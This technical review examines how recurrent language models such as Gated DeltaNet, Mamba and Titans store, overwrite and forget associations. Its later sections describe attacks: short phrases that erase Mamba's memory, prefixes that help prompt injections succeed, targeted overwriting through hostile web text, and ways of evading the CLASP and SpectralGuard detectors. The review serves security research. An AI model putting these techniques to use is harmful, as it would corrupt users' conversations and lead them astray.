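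Above 8,000 tokens, the estimated number of pairs the Gated DeltaNet model recalled fell from 170 to 60 and then to 20. Overload could cause this if new writes damage recent pairs as well as old ones, but so could length, since the model had never been trained on the task with longer texts. The experiment can't separate the two, because longer texts always contained more pairs. Recall with full attention also fell, to 26.6% at 128,000 tokens, even though it still stored every pair, so a full memory can't explain all of the decline at great length.

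Recall after training depended on the task. When both keys and values were UUIDs, Sparse Delta Memory's score rose from 6% to 77% at 4,000 tokens, but the scores of both fixed-size memories collapsed above 8,000. On a task with a few facts scattered through ordinary text, Sparse Delta Memory scored 67% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 51% for full attention. In another run, Cabannes and colleagues trained it to reproduce a whole text of 16,000 tokens. That text contained far more information than a few hundred key-value pairs, so storage capacity did not limit its earlier scores.

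### Text longer than the training sequences

Some recurrent models fail on long texts even when the task doesn't require recalling a long list. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) studied this in Mamba-2, whose layers use the additive rule with a forget gate. It found that these models stop working properly on texts longer than those they were trained on because they have not learned to forget.

During training, the models became better at recalling earlier text but worse at clearing it from memory. If every training text fits in the memory, a model can do well without removing anything. When it is later given a longer text, its memory fills with content that it never learned to remove. In the experiments, Mamba-2 learned to forget only when its training texts were longer than a threshold for each memory size. A larger memory needs longer training texts, so enlarging the memory without changing the training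 can make this failure more likely.

After continued training, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters retrieved a single hidden passkey from a context of 256,000 tokens with near-perfect accuracy. This shows that such a memory can preserve an important item for a very long time, but not that it can hold many items.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) tested a remedy called State Passing on several architectures, including the original Mamba and Mamba-2, whose official versions were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. State Passing starts some training sequences with the memory left over from other text instead of an empty one, so the model trains on the kinds of crowded memory that occur late in a long document. After brief training with this method, models previously trained on about 2,000 tokens could handle sequences of 128,000.

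The memory had not grown, so its size could not have caused the original failure. However, working properly at 128,000 tokens is a weak test of recall, because a model can predict the next word well from recent text alone. It may have learned to discard old content without harming its predictions, while recalling no more of that content than before.

A long text may therefore disable a model trained only on short ones, even if the text contains few distinct associations. An attacker would only need to supply enough text. Models trained on very long texts are less vulnerable to this.

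### Which comparisons can tell the causes apart?

A comparison can identify a cause only if it changes one thing at a time. The studies differ in what they kept constant.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Cause it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlag and colleagues, rising load | Pairs and length of transformed keys | Task, with training at each load | Full memory |
| Cabannes and colleagues, type of key | Form of the keys | Model and number of pairs | Similar keys |
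| Cabannes and colleagues, list training | Training | Size of the memory | Untrained load |
| State Passing | Training | Size of the memory | Untrained length |
| Larson, 48 pairs | Load and amount of training | Model | None |

Differences in training data may confound the comparison between key types. A model may score poorly on UUIDs because the keys are not distinct enough, or because it saw fewer lists of UUIDs than lists of words in training.

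Cabannes and colleagues provide a better test of memory size in their 1.4-billion-parameter models. They kept 16 heads and the same number of addressing parameters but changed how the layer combines the scores, which raised the number of slots per head about 60 times, from 961 to 57,600. Average accuracy on eight RULER retrieval tasks rose from 27.2% to 40.9%. Dividing a memory of the same total size among 16 heads instead of two raised accuracy from 36.3% to 40.9%, so the arrangement of a memory matters as well as its size.

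Recall also depends on the write rule. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that, in models with 1.3 billion parameters, separate controls for erasing and writing improved retrieval among competing keys compared with Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. If the older layers had already been using their full capacity, changing only the write rule should have helped less.

A full-attention model trained the same way is a useful control because it has no fixed-size memory to fill. If it succeeds where a recurrent model fails, the task can be learned, and the memory layers are the likely cause of the failure. If both models fail, as in Larson's experiment, the result provides little evidence about memory of any kind.

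Similar keys and insufficient training are the hardest causes to separate, because a model learns to keep keys apart through training. The 400 extra steps may have given the Gated DeltaNet model more distinct keys, made it write more weakly at unimportant tokens, or slowed its forgetting. The scores fit any combination of these. Measuring the keys, write strengths and forget gates on the same lists before and after training would help separate them. Cabannes and colleagues measured write-slot sharing only in Sparse Delta Memory, so we don't know how similar Gated DeltaNet's keys were in the 200-pair test.

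## Does a Titans-style neural memory hold more than a matrix?

A neural memory can hold more associations than a matrix with keys of the same length, but mainly because it has more weights. To recall arbitrary values exactly, either kind needs at least one weight for every number it has to return. The published capacity proofs do not show that depth adds capacity beyond what the extra weights provide. They also describe what the memory could store with suitable weights, which may be far more than it does store after a single pass over a text. Later text can still overwrite earlier text in a neural memory, but how much a write under one key changes the value recalled with another no longer depends only on the overlap between the two keys.

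### How a Titans memory writes

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a family of language models whose long-term memory is a small network M, usually with two or more layers. To look something up, the model passes a query through M and leaves the weights alone. To store a value v under a key k, it measures the squared error

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which gives the direction in M's weights that increases the error fastest. It then makes two updates:

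U ← ηU − θ∇ℓ

M ← αM + U

Here θ is a learning rate, α is the forget gate, and U is a running update. The momentum η determines how much of the previous update carries over to the next token. The model computes θ, α and η from the current token.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because the gradient is zero for an association that M already returns correctly. In a matrix memory with keys of length one, the size of the gradient is proportional to the length of the residual. In a neural network, the gradient's size also depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight, so residuals of the same length can produce writes of different sizes.

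Titans adds momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the memory might then miss important text that follows. Momentum spreads one write over many tokens. Suppose a matrix memory has η = 0.9 and no forgetting, one write removes a tenth of the residual, and later tokens produce no gradient of their own. The memory then returns 10% of the new value after the first token, 52% after seven, 90% after 22, and eventually 100%. If the first step had removed a fifth of the residual, the memory would end up returning twice the value. The delta rule never overshoots like this when β is at most 1.

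Momentum also lets a short hostile passage keep changing the memory after the passage ends. The model can prevent this by lowering η when the subject changes, which is one reason Behrouz and colleagues made η depend on the token.

### Writing in chunks

To run efficiently on parallel hardware, the model divides the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk from the weights at the chunk's start, so writes within a chunk cannot correct one another. Suppose the model writes v and then v′ under the same key in an empty matrix memory, with β = 0.5 and no momentum. If it updates the memory after each token, the memory returns 0.25v + 0.5v′, which gives the later value more weight. If both writes fall in one chunk, the memory returns 0.5v + 0.5v′. Within a chunk, the delta rule gives the newer value no more advantage over the older one than the additive rule does.

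Momentum can even give the older value more weight. For a layer with momentum and forgetting, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) calculates how much each token has contributed by the end of its chunk. If the layer forgets almost nothing and carries over nearly all of each update, the first token of a 512-token chunk counts 512 times and the last token once. With that layer's base learning rate of 0.01, the first token's total weight can reach 5.12. Later tokens can catch up if their momentum carries over into the next chunk.

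Repetitive text is also more of a risk than under the token-by-token delta rule, where repeats soon stop changing the memory. In a plain matrix memory, n identical writes in one chunk multiply the residual error by 1 − nβ, so the error grows whenever nβ exceeds 2. At β = 0.2, sixteen repeats multiply it by −2.2, which more than doubles its size and reverses its sign. A well-trained model probably keeps its steps small enough to avoid this on ordinary text, but the formula does not rule it out for text chosen by an attacker.

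### Writing from attention outputs

In the Titans variant called memory as a context, the model processes the text one segment at a time. It queries the memory with each new segment before writing anything from that segment. It then concatenates some fixed vectors learned in training, the vectors it just retrieved, and the segment itself. An attention layer reads the combined sequence, and the model computes the new keys and values from the layer's outputs.

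The memory therefore stores a processed version of the text, mixed with what it already held. Behrouz and colleagues argue that attention helps the memory store only useful information. An attacker would have to find words that still produce the right key and value after this mixing. The surrounding text in the segment and anything the memory returned can change the result. The memory-as-a-gate variant skips this extra step and writes to memory directly from the input.

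### The delta rule as a special case

If M is a single matrix S, the gradient is 2(Sk − v)kᵀ, so with no momentum (η = 0) and no forgetting (α = 1), the update is the delta rule with β = 2θ. The earlier results for delta-rule memories therefore apply exactly to a one-layer Titans memory with these settings and a chunk size of one.

Behrouz and colleagues also describe their memory as a generalisation of Gated DeltaNet, but their equations do not quite match the gated delta rule. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the memory before computing the residual, whereas Titans computes the residual from the memory before it shrinks. When (5, 4) overwrites (1, 2) in the first section's example, with α = 0.8 and β = 1, the gated delta rule returns (5, 4). The one-layer Titans rule returns (4.8, 3.6) because it subtracts the full old value from the already shrunken memory. The difference is small when α is close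 to 1.

*Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) represents Titans with a matrix updated by the rule M ← 0.99M + 0.1vkᵀ and finds that similar keys interfere. This is the additive rule with a constant forget gate. It leaves out Titans' residual, hidden layer and momentum, so the finding doesn't establish whether similar keys interfere in Titans itself.

### What the ATLAS proofs establish

*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Titans, gives three bounds on how many associations a memory can recall exactly. It proves that a matrix memory can recall at most on the order of d pairs with linearly independent keys, where d is the key length. The proof counts equations and gives a bound of exactly d, which the second section derived from rank.

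For a network with at least two layers, they state a lower bound of order d·dᵥ, where dᵥ is the length of a value, and a much larger upper bound that grows with depth. They conclude that deeper memories hold more, but their proof does not support this, for three reasons.

- The theorem counts only pairs with linearly independent keys. A space of d dimensions contains at most d such keys, so no memory of any size can store more than d pairs of this kind. With d and dᵥ both 128, the stated lower bound would be of order 16,384.
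- The proof assumes that all keys activate the same hidden units. The network then acts as a single linear map plus a constant, and the proof itself arrives at a limit of d. A network can exceed a matrix only when different keys activate different units.
- The proof contains no argument for the lower bound. The upper bound is true but far too loose to be useful: for d = 128 and one hidden layer of 512 units, its expression comes to more than 268 million pairs.

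A network can nevertheless store more than d pairs exactly. In the first section's example, the keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a two-column matrix that recalled the first two values exactly had to return (3, 2) for the third. Suppose we add one hidden unit that computes max(0, 0.6x + 0.8y − 0.9) for a key (x, y). Its output is 0.1 for the third key and zero for the other two. Multiplying that output by (−20, 20) and adding the result to the matrix's output changes (3, 2) to the correct value, (1, 4), and leaves the first two values unchanged, so the memory recalls all three exactly.

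The same construction works for any set of distinct unit-length keys. Each key gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just above its largest overlap with any other key. A network with 512 hidden units can therefore recall at least 512 arbitrary values exactly, compared with 128 for a 128 by 128 matrix. But the memory formula in *ATLAS* has no thresholds, so this guarantee does not apply to it. Nearly identical keys would also need very large output weights, which magnify any error in the query.

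Counting equations also gives an upper limit on how many values a network can store. Storing N arbitrary values of length 128 means satisfying 128N equations, and a network with fewer than 128N weights can do this only for special values. The table compares these limits for keys and values of length 128.

| Memory | Weights | Most arbitrary values recalled exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 16,384 | 128 |
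| Network with 512 hidden units | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| Matrix with degree-2 features | 1,073,280 | 8,385 |
| Matrix with degree-3 features | 46,866,560 | 366,145 |

In every row, the ceiling is one value for every 128 weights, so a neural memory has a higher ceiling for exact recall only because it has more weights. The top-1 thresholds in the second section are proved only for matrices, and top-1 recall in a network can't be inferred from this count.

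### Polynomial features

The last two rows of the table come from the third bound in *ATLAS*. Before storage, the model expands each key into all products of up to p of its entries, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. The expanded key has (d + p)!/(d!p!) entries, which is of order dᵖ when p is fixed. A matrix memory that stores expanded keys can recall at most that many arbitrary values exactly, by the same rank argument as before. The proof is sound and holds for any write rule. Unit-length keys fall slightly short of this limit because the squares of their entries always add up to one.

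Expansion also makes similar keys less alike. If the model uses only the products of exactly two entries, and scales them so that the expanded key has length one, an overlap of c becomes c². For a new value to outweigh an old one, the expanded keys must overlap by 0.62, so the original keys must overlap by 0.79.

Expansion also slows flooding. With d = 128, it takes about 5,700 full-strength writes under random keys to halve an old association, compared with 89 without expansion. The expanded memory takes 64 times as many writes and is about 65 times as large. Both write counts follow from the delta rule, as in the third section, and nobody measured them in a trained model.

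In tests on BABILong, a benchmark that hides facts in very long documents, *ATLAS* reports accuracy above 80% at ten million tokens, a length at which Titans' performance dropped. The paper attributes the improvement to polynomial features, a different optimiser, and writes that take several recent tokens into account, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### What one pass over the text stores

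A matrix memory can reach its capacity limit if gradient descent goes over all the pairs repeatedly, and the *ATLAS* proof for matrices relies on this. Titans takes one gradient step for each token and then discards the token. For a full-strength delta-rule matrix in a random stream, taking only one step per token lowers the number of recoverable associations from more than a thousand to about 150. The work covered here gives no comparable formula for a neural memory, where the effect of a single step is harder to predict.

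A reason given in *Modular TTT* (2026) is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to the same write. Suppose a memory multiplies its key by a weight w = 1 and has to learn to return 2 for the key 1, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| How the memory represents w = 1 | Reading after one step |
|---|---|
| A single weight, 1 | 1.02 |
| Two weights, 1 × 1 | 1.04 |
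| Two weights, 10 × 0.1 | 3.00 |

The third memory overshoots the target by as much as it originally fell short. Training such a model means finding weights that both store the right content and respond well to the next write. *Modular TTT* found that deeper memories did no better than shallow ones in its experiments, and attributes this to the extra difficulty of training.

Behrouz and colleagues compared memories of one to four layers and report that each added layer lowered perplexity at every text length but also slowed training.

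| Memory | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 92.68% |
| One linear layer instead of a deep network | 28.49 | 85.34% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 85.60% |

Depth helped this model, but removing the forget gate lowered long-context accuracy almost as much as replacing the deep network with a linear one. Adding a layer of the same width also adds weights, so a gain from depth may come partly from having more weights.

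The memory module alone did much better than older designs at finding one fact in 16,000 tokens. On one of three such tests, it scored 80.6%, while DeltaNet and an earlier test-time-training model scored zero. This is good evidence that the module can keep a single fact through a lot of other text. The tests don't measure how many facts it can keep, because each required only one.

### How a write under one key changes another

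In a matrix memory, a write under k changes the reading at another key by β times their overlap times the residual. A similar formula holds approximately for a network. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives that shows how each number in M(x) changes with each weight. Leaving momentum and forgetting aside, a write of v under k changes the weights by 2θJ(k)ᵀ(v − M(k)). To first order, the output at a query q changes by J(q) times that amount:

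change at q ≈ 2θ J(q)J(k)ᵀ(v − M(k)).

The product J(q)J(k)ᵀ is the *neural tangent kernel*. The network behaves like a matrix memory in which the gradient at k serves as a much longer key. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes the kernel as the result of treating a network as linear in its weights near their starting point. For a matrix memory, the kernel is the overlap times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

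For a two-layer network M(x) = Aσ(Bx), where σ is the activation function of the hidden units, the kernel is

[σ(Bq)ᵀσ(Bk)]I + (qᵀk)AD(q)D(k)Aᵀ.

D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each hidden unit's activation function at x. The first term comes from changes in the output layer and is large when the two keys activate the same hidden units. The second comes from changes in the first layer and also requires the keys themselves to overlap.

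The first term need not vanish for orthogonal keys. Take a very wide network with random weights whose hidden units set negative inputs to zero (ReLU units), and let the two layers contribute equally to the kernel when q = k. Dividing the kernel by its value at q = k gives a similarity that can replace the overlap:

| Overlap between the keys | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel similarity | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1 |

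Every junk write in this network therefore slightly affects every old association, even if their keys are orthogonal. High overlaps have slightly less effect than in a matrix, so the threshold of 0.62 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.68. With d = 128, it takes about 290 full-strength writes under random keys to halve an old association, compared with 89 in a matrix. These figures are for an idealised random network. A memory trained for its task may separate keys much better or worse.

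They also assume that the kernel stays the same while the memory changes. *HyperMLP* (2026) states that if the kernel remains nearly constant during training, the network's outputs change approximately as the fixed kernel predicts. The kernel can remain nearly constant in a very wide network whose weights move only slightly from their starting values, but it may not in a small memory that takes thousands of steps, since each write can change which hidden units respond to a key.

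### Which matrix results carry over?

A matrix, like any other memory that returns a single output for each query, cannot return both an old and a new value for the same key. Adding layers or weights can help only when the old and new values have different keys.

The other results depend on the kind of memory.

| In a delta-rule matrix memory | In a neural memory |
|---|---|
| At most d arbitrary values have exact recall | Fails; the number of weights sets the limit |
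| Random writes gradually erase old associations | Approximately true with a fixed kernel, but at a different rate |
| Without a forget gate, writes do not affect a query orthogonal to all their keys | Fails, because orthogonal keys can share hidden units |
| The values written later do not affect how much of an old association survives | Fails, because they change the kernel |
| A later write under the same key moves the reading towards the new value | True across chunks if steps are small enough and momentum does not interfere |
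| Above an overlap of 0.62, one full-strength write puts the new value ahead | With a fixed kernel, applies to kernel similarity instead |

The fourth row adds a new choice for an attacker, the junk values, because in a network these change the hidden layer and therefore the effect of every later write. An attacker might be able to use this, but finding such values would require detailed knowledge of the memory's current weights.

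The forget gate also shrinks readings faster in a deeper memory. Multiplying a matrix by α multiplies every reading by α. In a network of L layers with ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying every layer by α multiplies the output by αᴸ. At α = 0.95, a reading halves after 14 tokens in a matrix, seven in a two-layer network and four in a four-layer one. If the memory adds the key to its output, as the one in *ATLAS* does, only the learned part shrinks.

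Forgetting can also make a network slower to learn. In the two-layer case, halving both layers reduces the kernel to a quarter, so the next write removes only a quarter as much of its residual at the same learning rate. If the gate set all the weights to zero, the gradient would also be zero, and the memory could not store anything again unless leftover momentum moved the weights. A matrix doesn't have this problem, because new associations can be stored in an empty matrix at full strength. Text that makes the gate shrink the weights close to zero could therefore erase a neural memory and also do lasting damage to its ability to learn. This follows from the formulas, but a real implementation could avoid it, for example by shrinking the weights towards learned starting values instead of zero.

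### What trained test-time-training layers do

Hu measured how much three trained models rely on correcting what their memory already returns. All three are test-time-training models with 24 layers. Two of them, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, have matrix memories. The third, also with 760 million parameters, has a small multilayer network as its memory, which makes it closer to Titans, although it has no momentum or forget gate.

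None of the three uses the plain squared error. Each layer first normalises the memory's output (rescales it to a standard mean and spread), then compares it with v − k instead of v. The gradient still contains one part from the memory's prediction and another from the target. Hu found that the prediction part averaged 25% to 32% of the length of the whole gradient, with the multilayer memory at 32%.

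Hu then changed the updates of the two matrix models while they read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, leaving all other weights unchanged.

| Update | Perplexity, 760 million | Perplexity, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction part removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction part removed, original gradient length restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No writes at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |

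Without any writes, perplexity rose more than fourfold, so both models depend heavily on their memory. Removing the prediction part raised perplexity by only about 3%. Most of that increase remained when Hu restored the gradient's length, so weaker writes do not explain most of it.

The small effect doesn't show that these models mostly add associations and seldom replace them. Removing the prediction does not turn the layer into an additive memory, because the rest of the gradient still depends on the current memory through the normalisation. A novel also gives a model little reason to replace a stored fact with a contradictory one. The penalty was generally larger later in each window of text, which would fit a build-up of outdated content, but Hu points out that the test did not isolate this cause.

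Hu measured small step sizes, about 0.001 to 0.04, in the two matrix models (see the third section). These are not plain write strengths, so putting them into the overwriting formulas does not give the number of hostile sentences needed to replace a fact. Only a test in which the text changes a fact could measure that, and Hu did not run one on the language models.

### An independent version of Titans

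There is less evidence on Titans itself. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the memory-as-a-context variant because no official code was available. They found that the original description did not specify several design choices, including the number of attention heads and whether the model predicts from all chunks or only the last. They also note that the original experiments did not isolate the effect of updating the memory at test time.

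Their models were small and read at most 512 tokens at a time. The memory helped in both tests that compared the model with and without it. Accuracy at predicting hidden words in news articles was 5.5% with the memory and 5.2% without it. For film recommendations, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 of an ordinary attention model that read the whole sequence at once. The team attributes the remaining gap to cutting the sequence into chunks. Larger chunks worked better but needed more computation.

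In another experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory, and mention limited capacity and interference as other possible causes. The experiment measured how well the model predicted words, which can fail to improve whether the memory stores a particular fact or loses it. They did not test whether the model could recall a list of associations, so their results with the rebuilt model do not show whether Titans holds more than a matrix.

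### Does the memory last between conversations?

The damage from an attack also depends on when the memory is reset to its starting state. *ATLAS* describes these memories as storing information only within one context and normally carrying nothing over once cleared. Hu reset the memory before each window of 2,048 tokens. If a service clears the memory between conversations, a hostile web page can corrupt only the conversation in which the model reads it, though that conversation may run to millions of tokens.

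Whoever runs the model decides whether to clear the memory, and the update rule works equally well without clearing. A service that saved a user's memory from one day to the next would also save anything an attacker had written to it. If the service shared one memory among several users, text from one user could change the answers the others receive.

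## What have attacks on working recurrent models shown?

A few words chosen by an attacker can make a Mamba language model lose part of what it has just read. Mamba's recurrent memory has a fixed size, but it does not use the delta rule. The reported attack shrinks the whole memory, much as a forget gate does, and does not depend on writing under a similar key. It had little effect on recall in two larger models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The evidence for Titans-style memories is only indirect.

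### Erasing Mamba's memory

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) built a recall test from 120 abstracts of recent machine-learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. A model read one abstract, one of seven short hostile phrases and six unrelated abstracts, and then answered the questions about the first abstract. Control prompts left out the phrase. The phrases were in plain language, and the attacker needed no access to the model's weights.

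The team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. The table gives the scores for prompts that, just before the questions, reminded the model to remember the first abstract.

| Model | Layers | No phrase | With the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Mamba | 0.275 | 0.083 to 0.275 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | Mamba-2 | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
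| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Attention | 0.058 | 0 to 0.217 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Attention | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Seven-eighths Mamba, the rest attention | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion | 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

Without the reminder, the phrases cut Mamba's average score by 62%, from 0.242 to 0.091. That percentage overstates the loss because Mamba started close to guessing. Across all four versions of the prompt, it answered 61.5% of the questions correctly without a phrase. Five of the seven phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by less than two points, which was not statistically significant. The reminder reduced the average loss in score to 40%, but a warning at the start of the prompt to ignore such phrases lowered Mamba's score even when no phrase followed.

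A further test makes it less likely that Mamba obeyed the phrases instead of losing the information. The most damaging phrase in a larger collection lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and a phrase of the same form with a harmless meaning still lowered it by 5.4.

Scoring errors can also look like memory loss. For one of the seven phrases, a common way of extracting the answer cuts off the answer's first letter, so a correct "True" counts as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues found that this error would have reduced Mamba's measured accuracy under that phrase from 59.7% to zero. The scores above do not contain the error.

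### Is the weakness specific to recurrent models?

Pythia is the closest match to Mamba, with the same size and training data, but it scored so close to chance that the attack could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3 answered nearly every question correctly with or without an attack phrase, which shows that a capable transformer can resist the attack. But its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and Mamba had no such training. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size to test. The comparison is therefore consistent with a weakness in recurrent memory, but the difference in training could also explain it.

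With the reminder, some phrases lowered Mamba-2's score and others raised it. A targeted search tried 95 phrases, and 37 of them brought the score to zero. The strongest phrase lowered accuracy from about 56% to about 46%. Because the search used the benchmark itself to choose phrases, some of the lowest scores may be partly due to luck, but luck alone is a poor explanation for as many as 37.

The seven phrases did not affect Jamba's recall. Its recall collapsed only under an optimised string containing a special end-of-text marker, and the same string also collapsed Pythia, which has no recurrent memory, so Le Mercier and colleagues treat this as a mixed failure. The marker alone did not harm Nemotron, whose score fell clearly under only one of the seven phrases. Jamba and Nemotron are both hybrids, and their attention layers can look up the original abstract even after the recurrent layers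 have lost it, which would explain why they did well.

### Does it help a later prompt injection?

A prompt injection is planted text that gives a model a new task. Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether injections succeed more often after a prefix similar to their memory-erasing phrases. The table shows the success scores, from 0 to 1, averaged over three kinds of task.

| Model | Injection alone | After the full prefix | After one part of the prefix |
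|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.403 | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.398 |

The full prefix helped the attacker most against Jamba, raising the score by 52%. Le Mercier and colleagues interpret this as a weakness specific to recurrent models. The last column is evidence against that interpretation, since one part of the prefix alone raised the score by 46% for both Jamba and the larger Llama, a pure transformer. Similar phrases also left Jamba's recall intact in the abstract test. The prefix may therefore have made the injected task more convincing without erasing anything. The experiment shows that a hybrid can be easier to hijack after such a prefix, but it did not measure whether memory loss was the reason.

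### Why the memory shrinks

Before adding new content, a Mamba layer multiplies the numbers in its memory by factors between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. These factors act like a forget gate. If a phrase keeps them low, the old content decays exponentially until the memory holds mostly what the phrase added.

This argument holds for any memory of this form, but how much it matters in practice depends on how low real words can push the factors. Ten tokens leave about six parts in a million of what was stored if each factor is 0.3, but about 90% if each is 0.99.

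Le Mercier and colleagues found that six chosen tokens erased almost all trace of an abstract from the memory of Mamba's first layer. After the abstract and the tokens, that memory had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the memory the same tokens produced on their own. Yet most strings optimised for this effect harmed recall less than the plain-language phrases did. Each later layer has its own memory, so clearing the first is not enough to make the model forget.

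The team proposes that a second stage, in the middle layers, causes the rest of the harm to recall, but the evidence for this is weak. They report a correlation of −0.97 between recall and the size of one middle layer's output just after the phrase. However, the output sizes and average recall scores they list for the control prompt and the seven phrases have a correlation of only about −0.2. The phrase affected by the scoring error has the largest output, yet it turned out to do little harm.

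### What carries over to the delta rule

*Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) traces Gated DeltaNet's forget gate to Mamba-2 and says the gate is meant to clear the memory quickly. The shrinking argument applies unchanged to Gated DeltaNet, because the delta-rule write can only shrink the old content further. If six tokens each produced a gate value of 0.3, less than 0.1% of the old content would remain, whatever the tokens' keys.

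The argument does not hold for plain DeltaNet because it has no gate. Six writes can affect at most six of a memory's 128 directions, so a short phrase could do serious damage only if the information to be erased lay in very few of them.

Results from Mamba-2 are more likely to apply to Gated DeltaNet than results from the original Mamba, because Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both use one gate for a whole head, while the original Mamba can shrink each part of its memory by a different amount. An attacker must lower many of these per-head gates at once, which Le Mercier and colleagues suggest makes effective phrases harder to find in Mamba-2. None of these experiments measured how low hostile text can push the gates of a Gated DeltaNet model.

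The Mamba results show that text can cause general forgetting in a gated memory. Flooding has a similar effect, but it works by adding many associations, while these phrases needed only a few tokens. The results are not evidence about targeted overwriting, because Mamba's write has no residual and the recall test did not measure whether the attacker could replace the original value with a chosen one.

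### Detecting the attack

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a detector that checks a document before the main model reads it. The detector runs the text through a separate Mamba model and uses the outputs of that model's layers to classify each token as hostile or harmless. They tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: one clean, one with hostile phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places.

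When the detector had seen the same phrases in training, it found 99.4% of the hostile résumés and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the others. A third of the test résumés were hostile, a far larger share than an employer would receive. If one in a thousand were hostile, the same error rates would give about four false alarms for every real detection.

The detector did worse on unfamiliar kinds of phrase. The team divided its 15 phrases into three groups and left one group at a time out of training. In the worst case, the detector missed 17% of the hostile résumés and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. The team did not test the detector on other kinds of document or against attackers who knew how it worked.

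*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes a detector that monitors the largest factor by which each layer multiplies its old memory. On 500 prompts, it caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts. When the attacker knew about it, detection fell to 80% and false alarms rose to 10%. A simpler version, which monitored a single layer, wrongly flagged 67% of harmless prompts.

These figures need independent confirmation, because the paper is a single-author preprint and several of its results are hard to believe. It reports that a Mamba model with only 130 million parameters solved 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, when models of that size normally solve almost none. It also reports that capping the monitored factor at 0.99 in a single layer cut accuracy from 100% to 2%, although the model reportedly worked normally at an average of 0.98. The hostile prompts in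 at least some of the detection tests were shuffled words, so the detector may have learned to recognise disordered text.

Even an accurate monitor of this kind would miss a targeted overwrite because, as Bonetto acknowledges, an attack could corrupt selected parts of the memory without lowering the monitored factor. Under the delta rule, for example, a gated write multiplies the old content along its key by α(1 − β) and everything else by α, so the largest factor is α for any β. With the gate fully open (α = 1), a full-strength write (β = 1) can replace a value completely while the monitored factor stays at 1. Le Mercier and colleagues' detector may have a similar weakness, because they trained it on memory-erasing phrases, which look nothing like a plausible sentence stating a false account number.

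### From words to keys

The overwriting results in the fourth section assume the attacker can choose keys directly, but a real attacker can use only keys that some text produces. Many of the ideal keys in the earlier calculations, such as 128 mutually orthogonal ones, may therefore be unavailable. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes test-time-training layers as also projecting each token to a key before they update the memory, so the same limit applies to them.

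Delta-rule layers usually scale keys to length one, so the attacker cannot strengthen a write by finding words with longer keys. They can strengthen it only by raising β, which has an upper limit, or by changing the value.

The surrounding text also affects what the model stores. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the stored value is the model's own hidden state at the next position, which depends on everything read so far, so the same hostile sentence can make the model store different content in different conversations. An attacker who plants the sentence on a web page does not know what the model will have read before it.

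The wording also has to work in enough heads at once. The 1.3-billion-parameter models of Hatamizadeh and colleagues have 16 heads in each recurrent layer, and each head has its own key of 128 numbers. But only a few heads may matter for one answer. In Larson's two-layer model, recall relied almost entirely on one of the two matrices.

These obstacles hinder an overwrite less than an efficient flood. A model that can update facts must give a restatement of the same subject a key close to the original, and training rewards this. Cabannes and colleagues saw this learned matching in Sparse Delta Memory when an item's value changed. An attacker who names the subject in the same words as the user benefits from this matching without knowing the keys.

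### How similar are the keys of trained models?

The overlap threshold of 0.62 would be more useful if we knew how often real sentences exceed it. The closest evidence for trained DeltaNet models is about the memory as a whole. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* tracked how much of the available rank a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet used as it processed text, and concluded that the models it studied predict the next token using much less than their nominal capacity.

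One possible reason is that the keys occupy only part of the space, which would make overlaps larger and flooding faster. But repeated values, weak writes or a strong forget gate could also leave a memory with low rank. Some of the unused capacity is still needed. Cutting the memory by half reduced recall in a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet, while the hybrid Qwen3.5 9B kept its original score after the same cut in its recurrent layers.

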